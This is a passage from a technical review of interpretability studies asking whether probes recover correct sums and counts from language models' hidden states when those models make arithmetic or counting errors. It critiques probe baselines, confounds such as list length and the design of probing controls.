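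In two examples from the paper by Sun and colleagues, the hundreds digit is one too high. The first is an illustration using 327 + 471 = 798, where the probe for the emitted digit outputs 8 and the probe for the correct digit outputs 7. The second is a word problem that the model answers with 2745 instead of 2645. In the first example, the tens digits, 2 and 7, sum to 9, as they did in 352 + 349.

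Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B also struggles with such sums. The hundreds digit can be too low in sums like 246 + 155 = 401, where a carry from the units passes through the tens, and too high in sums like 256 + 142 = 398, where nothing carries. When the models got the first digit wrong, the remaining digits often kept the answer close to the true sum, as in 391 for 401 or 400 for 398. This could explain why Gemma's tens digit was also wrong in two thirds of its errors.

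In the range that Sun and colleagues used, 32,400 sums have tens digits that add up to 9. A model that used only the tens column and guessed on these sums would get the hundreds digit wrong 5% of the time. Gemma was wrong 1% of the time. Even if all of its errors were on these sums, it would still have got 90% of these sums right, so its state at the equals sign must usually contain some information about the units.

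Larger models also make close carry errors in both directions, and Bie and colleagues found these much more frequent than any other carrying error.

### Digit codes and noisy carries

A model that stores numbers digit by digit would likely make errors in single digits. Levy and Geva fed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 and fitted circular probes for their digits in various bases. In base 10, the probes got every digit of a held-out number right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In base 5, they did so 67% and 72% of the time, and in no other base did they exceed 16%.

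Levy and Geva also checked whether Llama uses this digit code. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they altered the hidden state of the first number at layer 3 to shift one digit by five, which would turn 375 into 325. The answer changed exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the output, though they allow that the model may hold other representations of the same number.

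A model with such a code can misread one digit and leave the others intact, giving an answer that is off by exactly 10 or 100. It can then confuse numbers that are far apart almost as easily as numbers that are close. When Llama was asked which of two numbers was larger, and they differed in only one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if that was the units digit and 8% if it was the hundreds digit. But these probes read numbers in the prompt, so they don't explain why a computed digit is so often off by one.

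Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate carries as a continuous quantity and then round it. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and stopped it at its first wrong digit, so that every state they studied followed a correct beginning. The correct digit in a column is the last digit of $r + c$, where $r$ is the sum of the column's own digits (the raw sum) and $c$ is the carry from the right. Their "carry potential" adds up the raw sums to the right, each with its place value:

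$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots, \qquad c = \lfloor \Phi \rfloor,$$

where $r_1$ belongs to the next column, $r_2$ to the one after it, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 327 + 471, $\Phi = 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98$, which falls just short of a carry. For 352 + 349 it is $0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01$, which just produces one.

Suppose the model's estimate of $\Phi$ contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\delta$ for the fractional part of $\Phi$ and $Q(z)$ for the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the probability of a wrong carry is

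$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

The predicted chance of a wrong carry is high when the value that determines the carry is near a whole number, and close to zero when it is halfway between two. Qwen's error rates followed this shape, with a fit of $R^2 = 0.80$ at $\sigma \approx 0.05$. With that much noise, the chance of a wrong carry would be 34% for 327 + 471 and 42% for 352 + 349. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. The noise model also predicts that most errors will be off by one, and 657 of the 705 errors on the fifth digit of the answer were.

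Noise of this kind fits Bie and colleagues' finding that frontier models' errors on borderline columns looked independent, so that a sum with $n$ such columns comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The noise account and Baeumel and colleagues' one-column rule make different predictions for some sums. In 349 + 349, the tens digits sum to 8, so a model that looks one column ahead should get the hundreds digit right, but $\Phi$ is again 0.98, so the noise account predicts as many errors as for 327 + 471.

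The model's final layer appears to contain the raw sum and the carry as separate information. At the fifth digit, logistic probes decoded the last digit of the raw sum with 98.6% accuracy and the correct carry with 96.8%. Accuracy was 98.8% for the emitted digit, 94.9% for the correct digit and only 82.4% for whether the answer was right. When Wen and colleagues mapped the states onto a plane, each emitted digit formed a cluster. States with the same raw sum formed strands that ran from one cluster to the next as the carry increased, and most wrong answers lay between clusters. Distances in the original 2,560-dimensional space showed the same order.

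They also moved states along one of these strands. An answer of 5 that should have been 4, with a potential of 1.96, changed to 4 after a small push, while changing a correct 5 with a potential of 2.36 took a push about five times as large. This supports a causal role for the carry direction, but the detailed comparison covers only four examples on a single strand. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports less success with Olmo-3-7B as it worked through sums in writing. Probes could read the carries, but replacing hidden states with ones from a sum with the opposite carry never produced the complete answer implied by the new carry in 64 test pairs.

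### Correcting the digit without knowing the carry

According to Wen and colleagues, a wrong state lies near the border between two digits, and the raw sum indicates which two. A probe that detects this closeness to the border can switch to the other digit. A simplified version of this shortcut would score very high on Sun and colleagues' test.

If all of Gemma's hundreds-digit errors are off by one and occur where the tens digits sum to 9, a simple rule can correct them. The rule keeps the digit Gemma writes unless the tens digits sum to 9, in which case it switches to the other candidate. In 327 + 471, the hundreds digits sum to 7, so the candidates are 7 without a carry and 8 with one. Gemma writes 8, and the rule returns 7. The rule doesn't use the units digits, although in these sums they alone determine whether there is a carry.

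Under this assumption, the rule corrects every wrong answer, but it also makes every right answer wrong when the tens digits sum to 9. On a random sample it would score 91%, compared with Gemma's own 99%. On a test set where Gemma got half the items wrong, the rule would get 100% of those items and 91% of the others, or about 95% overall, because only about 9% of the items Gemma got right have tens digits that sum to 9. An error detector that flagged every sum of this type would have the same accuracy, and the best real detector reached 95.4%.

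Balancing right and wrong items makes this possible. Gemma gets at most about 10% of sums wrong when the tens digits add up to 9. In the balanced set, Gemma's answers to about 92% of such sums would be wrong, so a probe trained on that set learns that the model's choice of carry is usually wrong for them.

Even a linear classifier could learn the rule. Let $r$ and $t$ be the raw sums of the hundreds and tens columns, and let $k$ be the carry that the model added, so that it emits $r + k$. The rule adds a carry whenever $t - k$ exceeds 8.5:

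| Tens digits sum to | Carry the model added, $k$ | $t - k$ | Carry the rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | 8 or less | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 9 or more | 1 |

The rule's digit is $i$ exactly when $10r + t - k$ lies between $10i - 1$ and $10i + 8$. If the state holds $r$, $t$ and $k$ along separate directions, a multi-class logistic probe can compute this weighted sum and separate the ten intervals, one for each digit.

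Nobody has shown that Sun and colleagues' probes work this way. The assumption about the errors is also too simple, though if it held for 90% of them, the rule would still score about 90%. The test would be more demanding if the items the model answered correctly also came only from sums whose tens digits add up to 9, because the rule would then get all of those items wrong and score 50% overall. Sun and colleagues describe balancing by digit and by correctness, but not by the type of sum.

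### What decodable operands show

Sun and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that the probes read the two numbers from the state and add them. They trained MLP probes to read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, with accuracy ranging from 88% for the tens digit of the first number to 100% for the units digit of the second. Probes for the correct sum did poorly at such early layers. Sun and colleagues argued that if probes could add, they should have decoded the sum as soon as the numbers were available.

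The result shows that a probe with 560 training items cannot learn to add from the states at layer 5. This is unsurprising, because recognising a digit is much easier to learn than addition. Each digit probe distinguishes at most ten categories, with dozens of examples for most of them. An adding probe must handle 36 pairs of hundreds digits, along with the carry, and has about 16 training sums per pair. The full numbers were also harder to recover than the separate digit accuracies suggest. If the six digit probes erred independently, they would get all six digits right on only 78% of sums.

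At later layers, a probe may have much less of the sum left to compute. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) tracked what linear probes could decode from Llama 3 8B as it added. Early layers contained the layout of the problem, middle layers contained each column's digit sum and signs of a carry, and only deeper layers contained the digits of the result. If a layer contains 3 + 4 = 7 and signs of a carry, a probe only has to add the carry to get the hundreds digit. Such a probe would fail at layer 5 and succeed later, as Sun and colleagues observed, whether or not the model had added the carry itself.

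The order in which quantities become decodable does not always show whether a probe is reading the correct digit or the values used to compute it. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found almost no information about the current digit before layer 24, where the raw sum, the correct digit and the emitted digit became decodable together. A probe for the correct digit at that layer could therefore be reading either the digit itself or the values used to compute it.

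Probes can also succeed before the model has computed the answer. Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described an example in an online comment about multiplication prompts like "7x24=168". Batson replaced hidden states with states from prompts that had a different answer. The model rarely gave the new answer when the states were replaced at layer 20, but the new answer became dominant between layers 22 and 24. Yet a linear probe was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20. Batson suspects that the probe read information about the inputs that attention had already copied forward. The layer at which a probe first works depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. A stronger test would measure how well a probe can predict the label from the inputs alone.

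Sun and colleagues write that the evidence does not fully justify the claim that probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer. They find it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the model's output layer may not fully decode. Raw sums and an uncertain carry would be information of this kind, so this explanation is compatible with both the shortcut and a rough estimate of the sum.

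### Word problems and second attempts

The probes kept much of their accuracy when the sums were part of longer solutions. Sun and colleagues took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, gave them new three-digit numbers and had Gemma write each step as an equation. On 685 steps, probes for the emitted digit reached about 92% accuracy, and probes for the correct digit reached between 80% and 90%. Detectors trained only on bare sums distinguished right steps from wrong ones with about 85% accuracy.

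The way Sun and colleagues chose steps gives newly trained probes an extra clue. They used the first equation if every equation in a solution was right, and otherwise the first wrong one. Right items therefore always came from the start of a solution, while wrong items could come from anywhere in it. The detectors trained on bare sums could not have learned this clue, so their 85% is more convincing. It shows that the signal they detect is present in both settings, but that signal could be a borderline tens column, which would also be present in both.

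The results were weaker when Gemma explained its steps freely in words. The best probe for the correct digit reached 69.0% accuracy, while the same type of probe reached 85.5% for the emitted digit. Logistic probes scored 64.1% for the correct digit and 87.0% for the emitted one. Gemma got half of the items wrong, so a probe with 69.0% accuracy overall could be right on as few as 38% of those items. The best detector reached 72%. On bare sums the two digits had been about equally easy to decode, so the signal for the correct digit seems to depend more on the format of the problem than the signal for the emitted digit does.

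Sun and colleagues also used a detector to prompt second attempts. When it flagged a step, they added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and let the model redo the equation. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. The most successful remarks corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the right ones unchanged. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method digit by digit and repaired 0.08% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and 18% of Gemma 3 4B's. These low rates do not rule out a stored correct answer, since it might not surface on a second attempt. They do show that detecting errors accurately is far from enough to get correct sums out of the model.

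### Probes trained on errors at their natural frequency

Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether a probe can repair wrong digits. They trained an MLP probe to predict the correct digit, without balancing right and wrong answers, then replaced the model's digits with the probe's predictions. Qwen3-4B got about 14% of its digits wrong. The probe corrected 32% of these and left 98% of the right digits unchanged. The correction rate was 34% for Gemma 3 4B and 42% for Qwen3-8B.

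These rates are far below the minimum of 80% implied by Sun and colleagues' result. Part of the gap may come from the task, since three long numbers are harder to add than two short ones. A shortage of errors in the training data is unlikely to explain it, because Qwen3-4B made at least one mistake in 72% of the problems and the training set contained 8,000 problems. The gap would be expected if probes gain much of their accuracy on balanced data by learning to predict a different answer from the model's on borderline sums. At natural error rates, the model is usually right even on those sums, so this strategy no longer improves accuracy.

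Wen and colleagues also built the digit from two probes, one for the raw sum and one for the carry. To see which part failed, they replaced each probe's output in turn with the true value. The method corrected 65% of the wrong digits with the true raw sum and the probe's carry, and 69% with the true carry and the probe's raw sum. They conclude that the model keeps the correct information and loses it when it picks a digit. The 65% figure gives that conclusion only modest support. A probe that always agreed with the model's own carry would correct almost none of the off-by-one errors, and choosing at random between the two most likely carries would correct half. The carry probe did only somewhat better than random choice, so Qwen's states held some evidence of the true carry in these cases, but not much.

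*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found even less evidence of the correct sum in failures, using a method that cannot learn to add. It studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 as they added two numbers that they had to recall, with a row of dots before the answer. Instead of training a probe on the sums, it checked which number tokens ranked highest in the hidden states. The correct sum ranked in the top two between 10 and 16 times more often when the model answered correctly than when it failed. The two numbers being added were easier to find in failures than in successes (55% versus 34% in DeepSeek V3, and 82% versus 72% in Kimi K2), so the models seem to have recalled the numbers without adding them. However, the method can miss a sum that the model holds in a form unlike its output tokens. Qwen3-4B holds the correct digit in such a form between layers 24 and 29, where trained probes can decode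 it but the unembedding matrix cannot.

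## Decoding the correct count when a model counts wrongly

Probes have recovered correct counts far more often than correct sums. When Qwen3-4B wrote a wrong digit in a sum, Wen and colleagues' probe found the correct digit about a third of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues' probes found the correct count for 85% to 96% of the word lists that a model had miscounted. These probes were not simply repeating the model's answers, but they could have relied on the length of the prompt, which grows with every item in the list.

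### How seven models miscount the same lists

Ait Hou and colleagues asked each model "How many items are inside the brackets?" and told it to return a single integer. Their 1,300 prompts covered every list length from 3 to 15 and five kinds of item: common English words, rare English words, words from one foreign language, words from several languages, and random strings of letters and digits.

The seven models make different kinds of errors, which suggests that they don't simply lose track of long inputs. Four of them tend to give a nearby even number when the list length is odd. Qwen 2.5 32B was right 40 percentage points more often on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Llama 3.1 70B counts too low and was never right on a list of more than 10 common words. OLMo 2 32B favours a few numbers, especially 11. These error patterns are distinct enough that a classifier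 given 40 wrong answers from one model identified the model 93% of the time. Models from the same family can also differ. Gemma 2 27B leans towards even numbers, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B gives the same mid-range number for most long lists.

Most of these errors disappear if the model writes a numbered list before it answers. With the list, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B reached at least 97% accuracy. So the models can tell the items apart, but this doesn't show that they had the count before writing the list, because the numbering puts the count into the text.

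### Scoring the probe on wrong items only

Ait Hou and colleagues used the 520 lists of common words for the probing experiment. They trained a ridge probe to predict the correct count using the hidden state from which each model starts its answer, and tested it on unseen lists.

One way to present the result is to count the lists on which the probe is right and the model is wrong. Probes of last-layer states gave 346 such lists for OLMo 2 32B and only 51 for Qwen 2.5 72B, though both probes were 96% accurate. The numbers differ because OLMo miscounted 363 lists and Qwen miscounted 59. For all seven models, the share of such lists is within about two percentage points of the probe's accuracy multiplied by the model's error rate. Any accurate counter whose errors are unrelated to the model's would produce the same share, including a short program that counts words. As Ait Hou and colleagues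 acknowledge, the raw number is therefore not evidence that the model encodes a count it does not output.

Dividing by the number of miscounted lists gives the probe's accuracy on wrong items:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Usual error | Correct-count probe, wrong lists | Matched probe, wrong lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | nearby even number | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | nearby even number | 85% | 45% |
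| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | too high | 86% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | nearby even number | 93% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | nearby even number, mostly too low | 90% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | a few favoured numbers | 95% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | too low | 96% | 76% |

Ait Hou and colleagues compare the correct-count probe with two baselines. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time, as expected from guessing among 13 counts. Always naming the most common correct count among the miscounted lists would score between 11% and 26%. The first baseline shows that the probe's success isn't an accident of how it was fitted, and the second shows that the miscounted lists aren't nearly all the same length. But a probe that took the model's answer and adjusted it for the model's usual errors would easily beat both baselines.

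Qwen's lists of 13 are a better test of that possibility. On common words, Qwen 2.5 32B counted 25% of them correctly, with an average miss of +0.15, which fits wrong answers that are mostly a mixture of 12 and 14. But when Qwen wrongly answers 12, the list more often has 11 words, and when it wrongly answers 14, the list more often has 15. A rule that used only Qwen's answer, the fact that it was wrong and Qwen's usual errors would therefore choose 11 or 15 and miss nearly all of the lists of 13 that Qwen miscounted. The probe was right on 85% of all lists of 13, so it must have been right on most of the miscounted ones. It therefore has some information about the list beyond Qwen's answer and whether that answer was wrong.

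All seven probes did worse on miscounted lists than on correctly counted ones, with gaps from half a point for R1-Distill to 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. Miscounted lists tend to be longer and may be harder to decode. Or the probes may rely slightly on the number the model emitted, as ridge probes can.

### Which other counting results exclude repetition

Few counting studies score their probes on only the items the model counts wrongly. But if a study reports both the probe's accuracy and the model's, the lower bound from the worked counting example still applies.

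*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) extends Sun and colleagues' method to models that take images as well as text. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues made four sets of 1,170 pictures, with one to nine simple shapes on a white background in each picture. They trained separate probes for the correct count, the count the model gave and whether the answer was wrong. A linear probe with a single numerical output did poorly, while the circular, logistic and MLP probes for the correct count exceeded an F1 score of 80%. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a probe finds with how often the probe is right when it names that class. The nine counts are equally common here, so F1 should be close to accuracy.

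In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked video models how many times an action repeats in a clip, with correct answers from 1 to 20. They trained logistic probes on 1,000 clips and compared the probes' predictions with the two strongest models' answers on about 10,000 clips of people exercising.

The table treats F1 as accuracy and averages each image model over the four sets of pictures.

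| Study | Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Minimum on wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | InternVL2-1B | 26% | over 80% | 73% |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | InternVL2-4B | 39% | over 80% | 67% |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | 69% | over 80% | 36% |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 82% | over 80% | 0% |
| Khoshnoodi and Bargal | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 13% | 25% | 14% |
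| Khoshnoodi and Bargal | Qwen3-VL-8B | 9% | 22% | 14% |

For the two InternVL2 models, the result cannot be explained by the probe repeating the model's answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe score of 80% would not rule this out, since the model itself is right that often. El-Shangiti and colleagues describe the scores for this model as near-perfect, and a score of 98% would mean that the probe is right on at least 89% of the pictures the model miscounts. The reported scores are probably slightly too high, because El-Shangiti and colleagues report each probe at the layer where it did best on the test pictures.

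The probes on exercise clips also do better than repeating the model's answer, but they recover few exact counts. Even if all of the probe's correct predictions for Cosmos-Reason2-8B fell on clips that the model got wrong, the probe would be right on only 29% of those clips. Khoshnoodi and Bargal rely mainly on average error, which is 3.05 repetitions for the Qwen3-VL-8B probe and 7.88 for the model itself. But always answering 10 would give an average error of 5.0 on these clips, so beating Qwen's answers is easy. Cosmos-Reason2-8B is a tougher comparison, with an average error of 3.91 against 2.49 for its probe. That probe's advantage comes largely from clips with many repetitions. On clips with 7 to 13 repetitions, the probe was within one of the correct count 39.7% of the time and the model 40.7%.

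They also made 10,000 artificial clips in which one feature changes periodically, as when a disc flashes or a pendulum swings. The probes came within one of the correct count on 91% and 92% of these clips. The models' average errors are consistent with answers of about 3 whatever the correct count, so a probe that only repeated those answers would not track the correct count.

Venkatesh's results for the small Llama model, which answers 8 for every list of 8 to 15 words, rule out just as clearly that the probe only repeats the model's answers. Even if the model were right on all the shorter lists, a probe that repeated its answers would have an $R^2$ of only 0.23. The best possible rule for converting the answers into counts would output 11.5 whenever the model wrote 8 and reach 0.77, well below the real probe's 0.99. Venkatesh also reports high $R^2$ values for two larger Qwen 2.5 models,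 but these mostly count correctly, so their correct and emitted counts are nearly identical and the probe could be decoding either.

### What a weak matched probe means

On miscounted lists, Ait Hou and colleagues found the emitted number much harder to decode than the correct count. Llama 3.1 70B writes each of these numbers as one token, so its unembedding matrix recovers the emitted number from the last hidden state without error, as Gemma's does for the first digit of a sum. The matched probe missed 24% of the emitted numbers, and those errors must come from the probe. Llama's hidden state therefore cannot encode the correct count more reliably than the wrong answer.

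One reason is that the probe is a ridge regression, which outputs a weighted sum and so suits a quantity that rises steadily. The correct count rises by one with each item, but for lists of 10, 11 and 12 Qwen's usual answers are 10, 12 and 12. If the state contained only a smooth count, the best weighted sum would follow nearly a straight line through these answers. It would output about 11 for a list of 11 and fail to match Qwen's answer on almost every miscounted list. Qwen's matched probe was right on 45% of them, so the state also contains something specific to Qwen's answer. A multi-class probe would be a fairer test. Using probes of that type on bare sums, Sun and colleagues found the correct digits and the emitted digits about equally easy to decode.

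Another reason is that some models have not yet determined their full answer at this point. Qwen, like Gemma, writes one digit per token. Of the 154 lists that Qwen 2.5 32B miscounted, 102 had 11, 13 or 15 items, and its wrong answers to such lists typically begin with 1, as the correct answers do. The state that Ait Hou and colleagues probed therefore usually produces a correct token, and the error comes one token later. Dai and Fan (2026) found direct evidence of this in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. When they copied a last-layer state from one counting prompt into another, the state determined only the first digit of the answer in models that split numbers into digits.

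Ait Hou and colleagues also tested the next position by supplying the 1 and letting the model continue. On a list of 11, Qwen 2.5 32B then gave 2 a probability of 0.885. When they applied the unembedding matrix to the middle layers, the correct second digit scored higher than the wrong one, which overtook it only in late layers. Training both probes at this second position would test the claim more directly, since that is where Qwen makes the mistake.

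R1-Distill has the weakest matched probe, at 40%, and it reasons in writing before it answers. If its states come from the end of the prompt, the number it will give may depend on text it has not yet written.

Ait Hou and colleagues consider the contrast between the two probes cleanest for Qwen and weaker for Llama and OLMo. I think Llama is the better evidence, because the gap between the two probes' scores matters less than whether the model has already made its error. Llama's state at the probed position goes on to produce the wrong number, and the probe still decodes the correct count there 96% of the time.

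The low matched score is evidence against one rival explanation, that the linear probe reaches the correct count by subtracting a signed error flag from the emitted number. To do this, the probe would need the emitted number in linear form, but for Qwen 2.5 32B, a probe of the same kind finds that number on only 45% of miscounted lists. A correction that relied on it is unlikely to be right 85% of the time.

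One image model, InternVL2-1B, shows a similar imbalance. Probes for its emitted count stayed at an F1 of 60–65%, although the correct count was easier to decode and error detectors exceeded 90%. These counts have a single digit, so a second token can't be the cause of the imbalance. Across the models, probes for the correct count scored best in earlier layers than probes for the emitted count did. One would expect this order if the model first gathered information about the picture and then chose an answer, but the early information need not be a finished count.

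El-Shangiti and colleagues also compare the weights of the two probes, using a score that is 1 if the probes read the same set of directions in the hidden state and 0 if those directions are perpendicular. The circular and MLP probes scored close to 0, which they take as evidence that the model stores correct and emitted counts in different places. I think this is weak evidence without a control. With 936 training pictures, many sets of weights can fit about equally well, and an MLP's random starting weights may lead to a low score even when both probes learn the same label. Training two probes for the correct count on separate halves of the pictures would show what score to expect in that case.

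Khoshnoodi and Bargal draw a stronger conclusion from their linear probe. The model's unembedding is also linear, so they argue that the output layer can use any count the probe can find. For counts from 10 to 19, though, a model that writes digit by digit only has to produce a 1 from the probed state, so a probe that distinguishes 14 from 17 there does not show that the output layer misread the count.

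### Lists whose length gives away the count

These results make it unlikely that the probes depend on the emitted answer, but they could still be detecting the length of the list. In Qwen's tokenizer, a sample list of 11 common words takes 11 tokens. The rest of the prompt never changes, so the final token's position equals the number of words plus a constant. An attention head (a component that mixes information from earlier tokens) could pass on this length without the model counting anything. For example, if a head spread its attention evenly over one fixed marker and $n$ words, the marker would receive weight $1/(n+1)$, which falls as the list grows.

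The models' own answers do not simply follow the number of tokens. Random strings need about four times as many tokens as common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Ait Hou and colleagues also gave Qwen 2.5 32B lists in which one item was a two-word phrase such as "new york". When the number of items was even, Qwen answered with that number in about 65–78% of cases and with the number of space-separated words in at most 12.5%. Qwen therefore has some information about items as distinct from words. But the probe was trained on lists in which items, words and tokens nearly always agree, so its training did not favor any one of them.

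Applying the same probe to other kinds of list would distinguish count from prompt length. A list of 11 random strings in the test set takes 49 tokens. If the probe still output 11, it could not be reading prompt length. Ait Hou and colleagues describe a transfer test of this kind for Qwen 2.5 32B but don't report its scores, which would be the most useful evidence on this question.

They do report that a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items failed to extrapolate to lists of 11 to 15. At each of the four layers they show, it never gave the correct count, and its average output stayed near 9.9 however long the list was. The probe could interpolate, however, getting more than 70% of lists right at a length between 11 and 14 when they left out only that length and trained on all the others.

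The probe's failure to continue to 11 and beyond is evidence against one version of the surface explanation, in which the state encodes token position linearly. The model could still encode position along a curve or in a form that levels off, as the weight $1/(n+1)$ does. The failure is equally evidence against the view that the model keeps a running total on a single linear scale, because the probe should have continued in that case too.

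In the last layer, the probe's output may level off near 10 for a simpler reason. Qwen is about to write 1 for every list of 10 to 15 items, and only lists of 10 had that next token in the probe's training data. A probe that learned to connect the token with 10 would output about 10 for all longer lists. The output also levels off at layer 4, which needs another explanation because the model is unlikely to have chosen a digit so early.

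Dai and Fan separated count from length. They first trained ridge probes on six models with sequences of identical items, at lengths where the models usually count correctly. With outputs rounded to whole numbers, the probes at their best layers matched or exceeded the models' own accuracy on counts left out of training. Beyond the length at which a model's counting breaks down, the probes were right at most 11% of the time, less often than the model itself. This looks quite different from the word-list result, but the probes had to extrapolate here, and the probe trained only on counts of 3 to 10 also failed when it had to extrapolate.

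Then Dai and Fan scattered the item to be counted among distractors and varied the count and the total length independently. Probes trained on these mixed sequences could decode both quantities to some degree, with $R^2$ from 0.70 to 0.99 for the count, along nearly perpendicular directions. So the models do represent count separately from length. But the probes trained on identical-item sequences did not transfer to the mixed ones. Even the newly trained probes found the exact count only 19–29% of the time, which was better than the model's own answer in three models and worse in the other three. Mixed sequences are also harder for the models, so part of this drop may occur because the models themselves lose the count. A drop would also be expected if the probes in the easier experiments had relied heavily on length.

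Venkatesh's lists are the most vulnerable to this problem. The 13 prompts differed only in the number of repeated words, and each word was one token, so anything in the hidden state that changes steadily with length would predict the count. In the small Llama model, $R^2$ was below zero before the first layer, where the final token's state cannot yet depend on the list, and above 0.99 immediately after it. One layer is enough to pass on a length signal but allows very little computation for counting. Garcia averaged the states of the counted entities and also found that $R^2$ reached most of its eventual value at the earliest layer.

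Venkatesh reports that the probe's errors were smaller for repeated words, which Llama miscounts, than for lists of different words, where Llama counted the test list correctly. In some middle layers, the average error was 0.09–0.25 for repeated words and 0.29–0.52 for different words. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model encodes the count more cleanly where it answers wrongly. But prompts that repeat one word differ only in length, while each new word in the other lists also changes the hidden state. The probe for repeated words therefore has less noise to ignore, which could make its errors smaller even if the model encodes the count equally cleanly in both cases.

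### Cues in pictures and video

The shapes in El-Shangiti and colleagues' pictures all have a fixed size and never overlap, so a probe could estimate the count from how much of the white background they cover. They also trained probes on the vision encoder, which processes the picture before the language model runs, and the MLP probes often reached their best scores there by the fifth or tenth layer. The count is therefore easy to extract from the model's representation of the picture, and decoding it is weak evidence that the language model has counted the shapes.

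El-Shangiti and colleagues identify a related weakness in their error detectors. Models make more mistakes on pictures with many objects, so a detector on the vision encoder can do well by telling crowded pictures from sparse ones. Detectors on later layers could use the same cue. The detectors can still be useful. Prompting models to retry the answers a detector flagged raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average. The largest gain took InternVL2-4B from 34.6% to 50.2% on one set of pictures, but asking it to reconsider every answer gave 50.9%, so most of that gain did not depend on the detector.

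For video, Khoshnoodi and Bargal made each artificial clip four seconds long so that duration could not reveal the count. But when every clip has the same length, the number of repetitions is the speed of repetition multiplied by four seconds, so a probe can predict the count from speed alone.

The number of frames makes actual counting even less likely. By default, Qwen3-VL-8B received 16 frames per clip. For clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, that is about one frame per repetition, which is too few to follow each flash or swing. The probe still came within one of the correct count on 93.5% of these clips, presumably because it learned to recognise the patterns that such sparse sampling produces at different speeds.

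The exercise clips offer fewer shortcuts, because people move at different speeds and the clips differ in length. Longer clips still tend to contain more repetitions, with a correlation of 0.62 over the full set. With the effect of duration removed, the correlation with the correct count was 0.71 for the predictions of the probe on Cosmos-Reason2-8B and 0.33 for the model's own answers. The probe therefore uses more than duration, but it predicts the exact count only a quarter of the time.

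## Testing whether a probe reads the question instead of a computed answer

If a probe computes a count from the length of a list, its accuracy is not evidence about whether the model counted. Every arithmetic probe has a version of this problem, because the question determines the correct answer and the hidden state may contain the question. Older controls for probing experiments mostly test whether the probe has memorised its training labels, which is a separate problem.

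### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds parts of speech in a model's states or just learns the tagging task. They gave every word a random tag, so "cat" might get tag 17 in every sentence, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. This second probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

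A linear probe trained on states from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP to 10 hidden units, its accuracy on real tags barely changed and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Much of the larger MLP's accuracy on real tags could therefore have come from memorisation.

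This control only works if the test words also occur in the training data. In arithmetic experiments the test questions are usually new, so no probe could learn a random answer for each one, and the control will score at chance whatever probe or state is used. Ait Hou and colleagues' shuffled-label probes scored at chance on word lists. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports the same pattern for parity, i.e. whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. For parity, the real probes' accuracy is good evidence that they read a computed answer, since a linear probe cannot compute parity from separately stored bits.

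It can compute a sum from separately stored digits, though. Suppose a state contains exact copies of 352 and 349 and nothing else. The logistic probe described earlier would add them and get the hundreds digit right for this and every new pair of numbers. With shuffled labels there is no rule to learn, so it would fall to chance. Its selectivity would be as high as possible, although the model had only copied the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that the state encodes the property, but this holds only if the probe could not have computed the property from something else in the state.

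Random labels don't isolate the probe's own contribution either, because a random label still depends on which word it belongs to, and the model's states contain that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself to produce tags. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, although the paper's other tests had suggested that this method was the least able to learn a task by itself.

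### Conditional probing

A control for this problem has to take account of what the question already provides. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, do this by training two probes. One sees a baseline $B$ together with the hidden state $h$, and the other sees $B$ with zeros in place of the state. The result is the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

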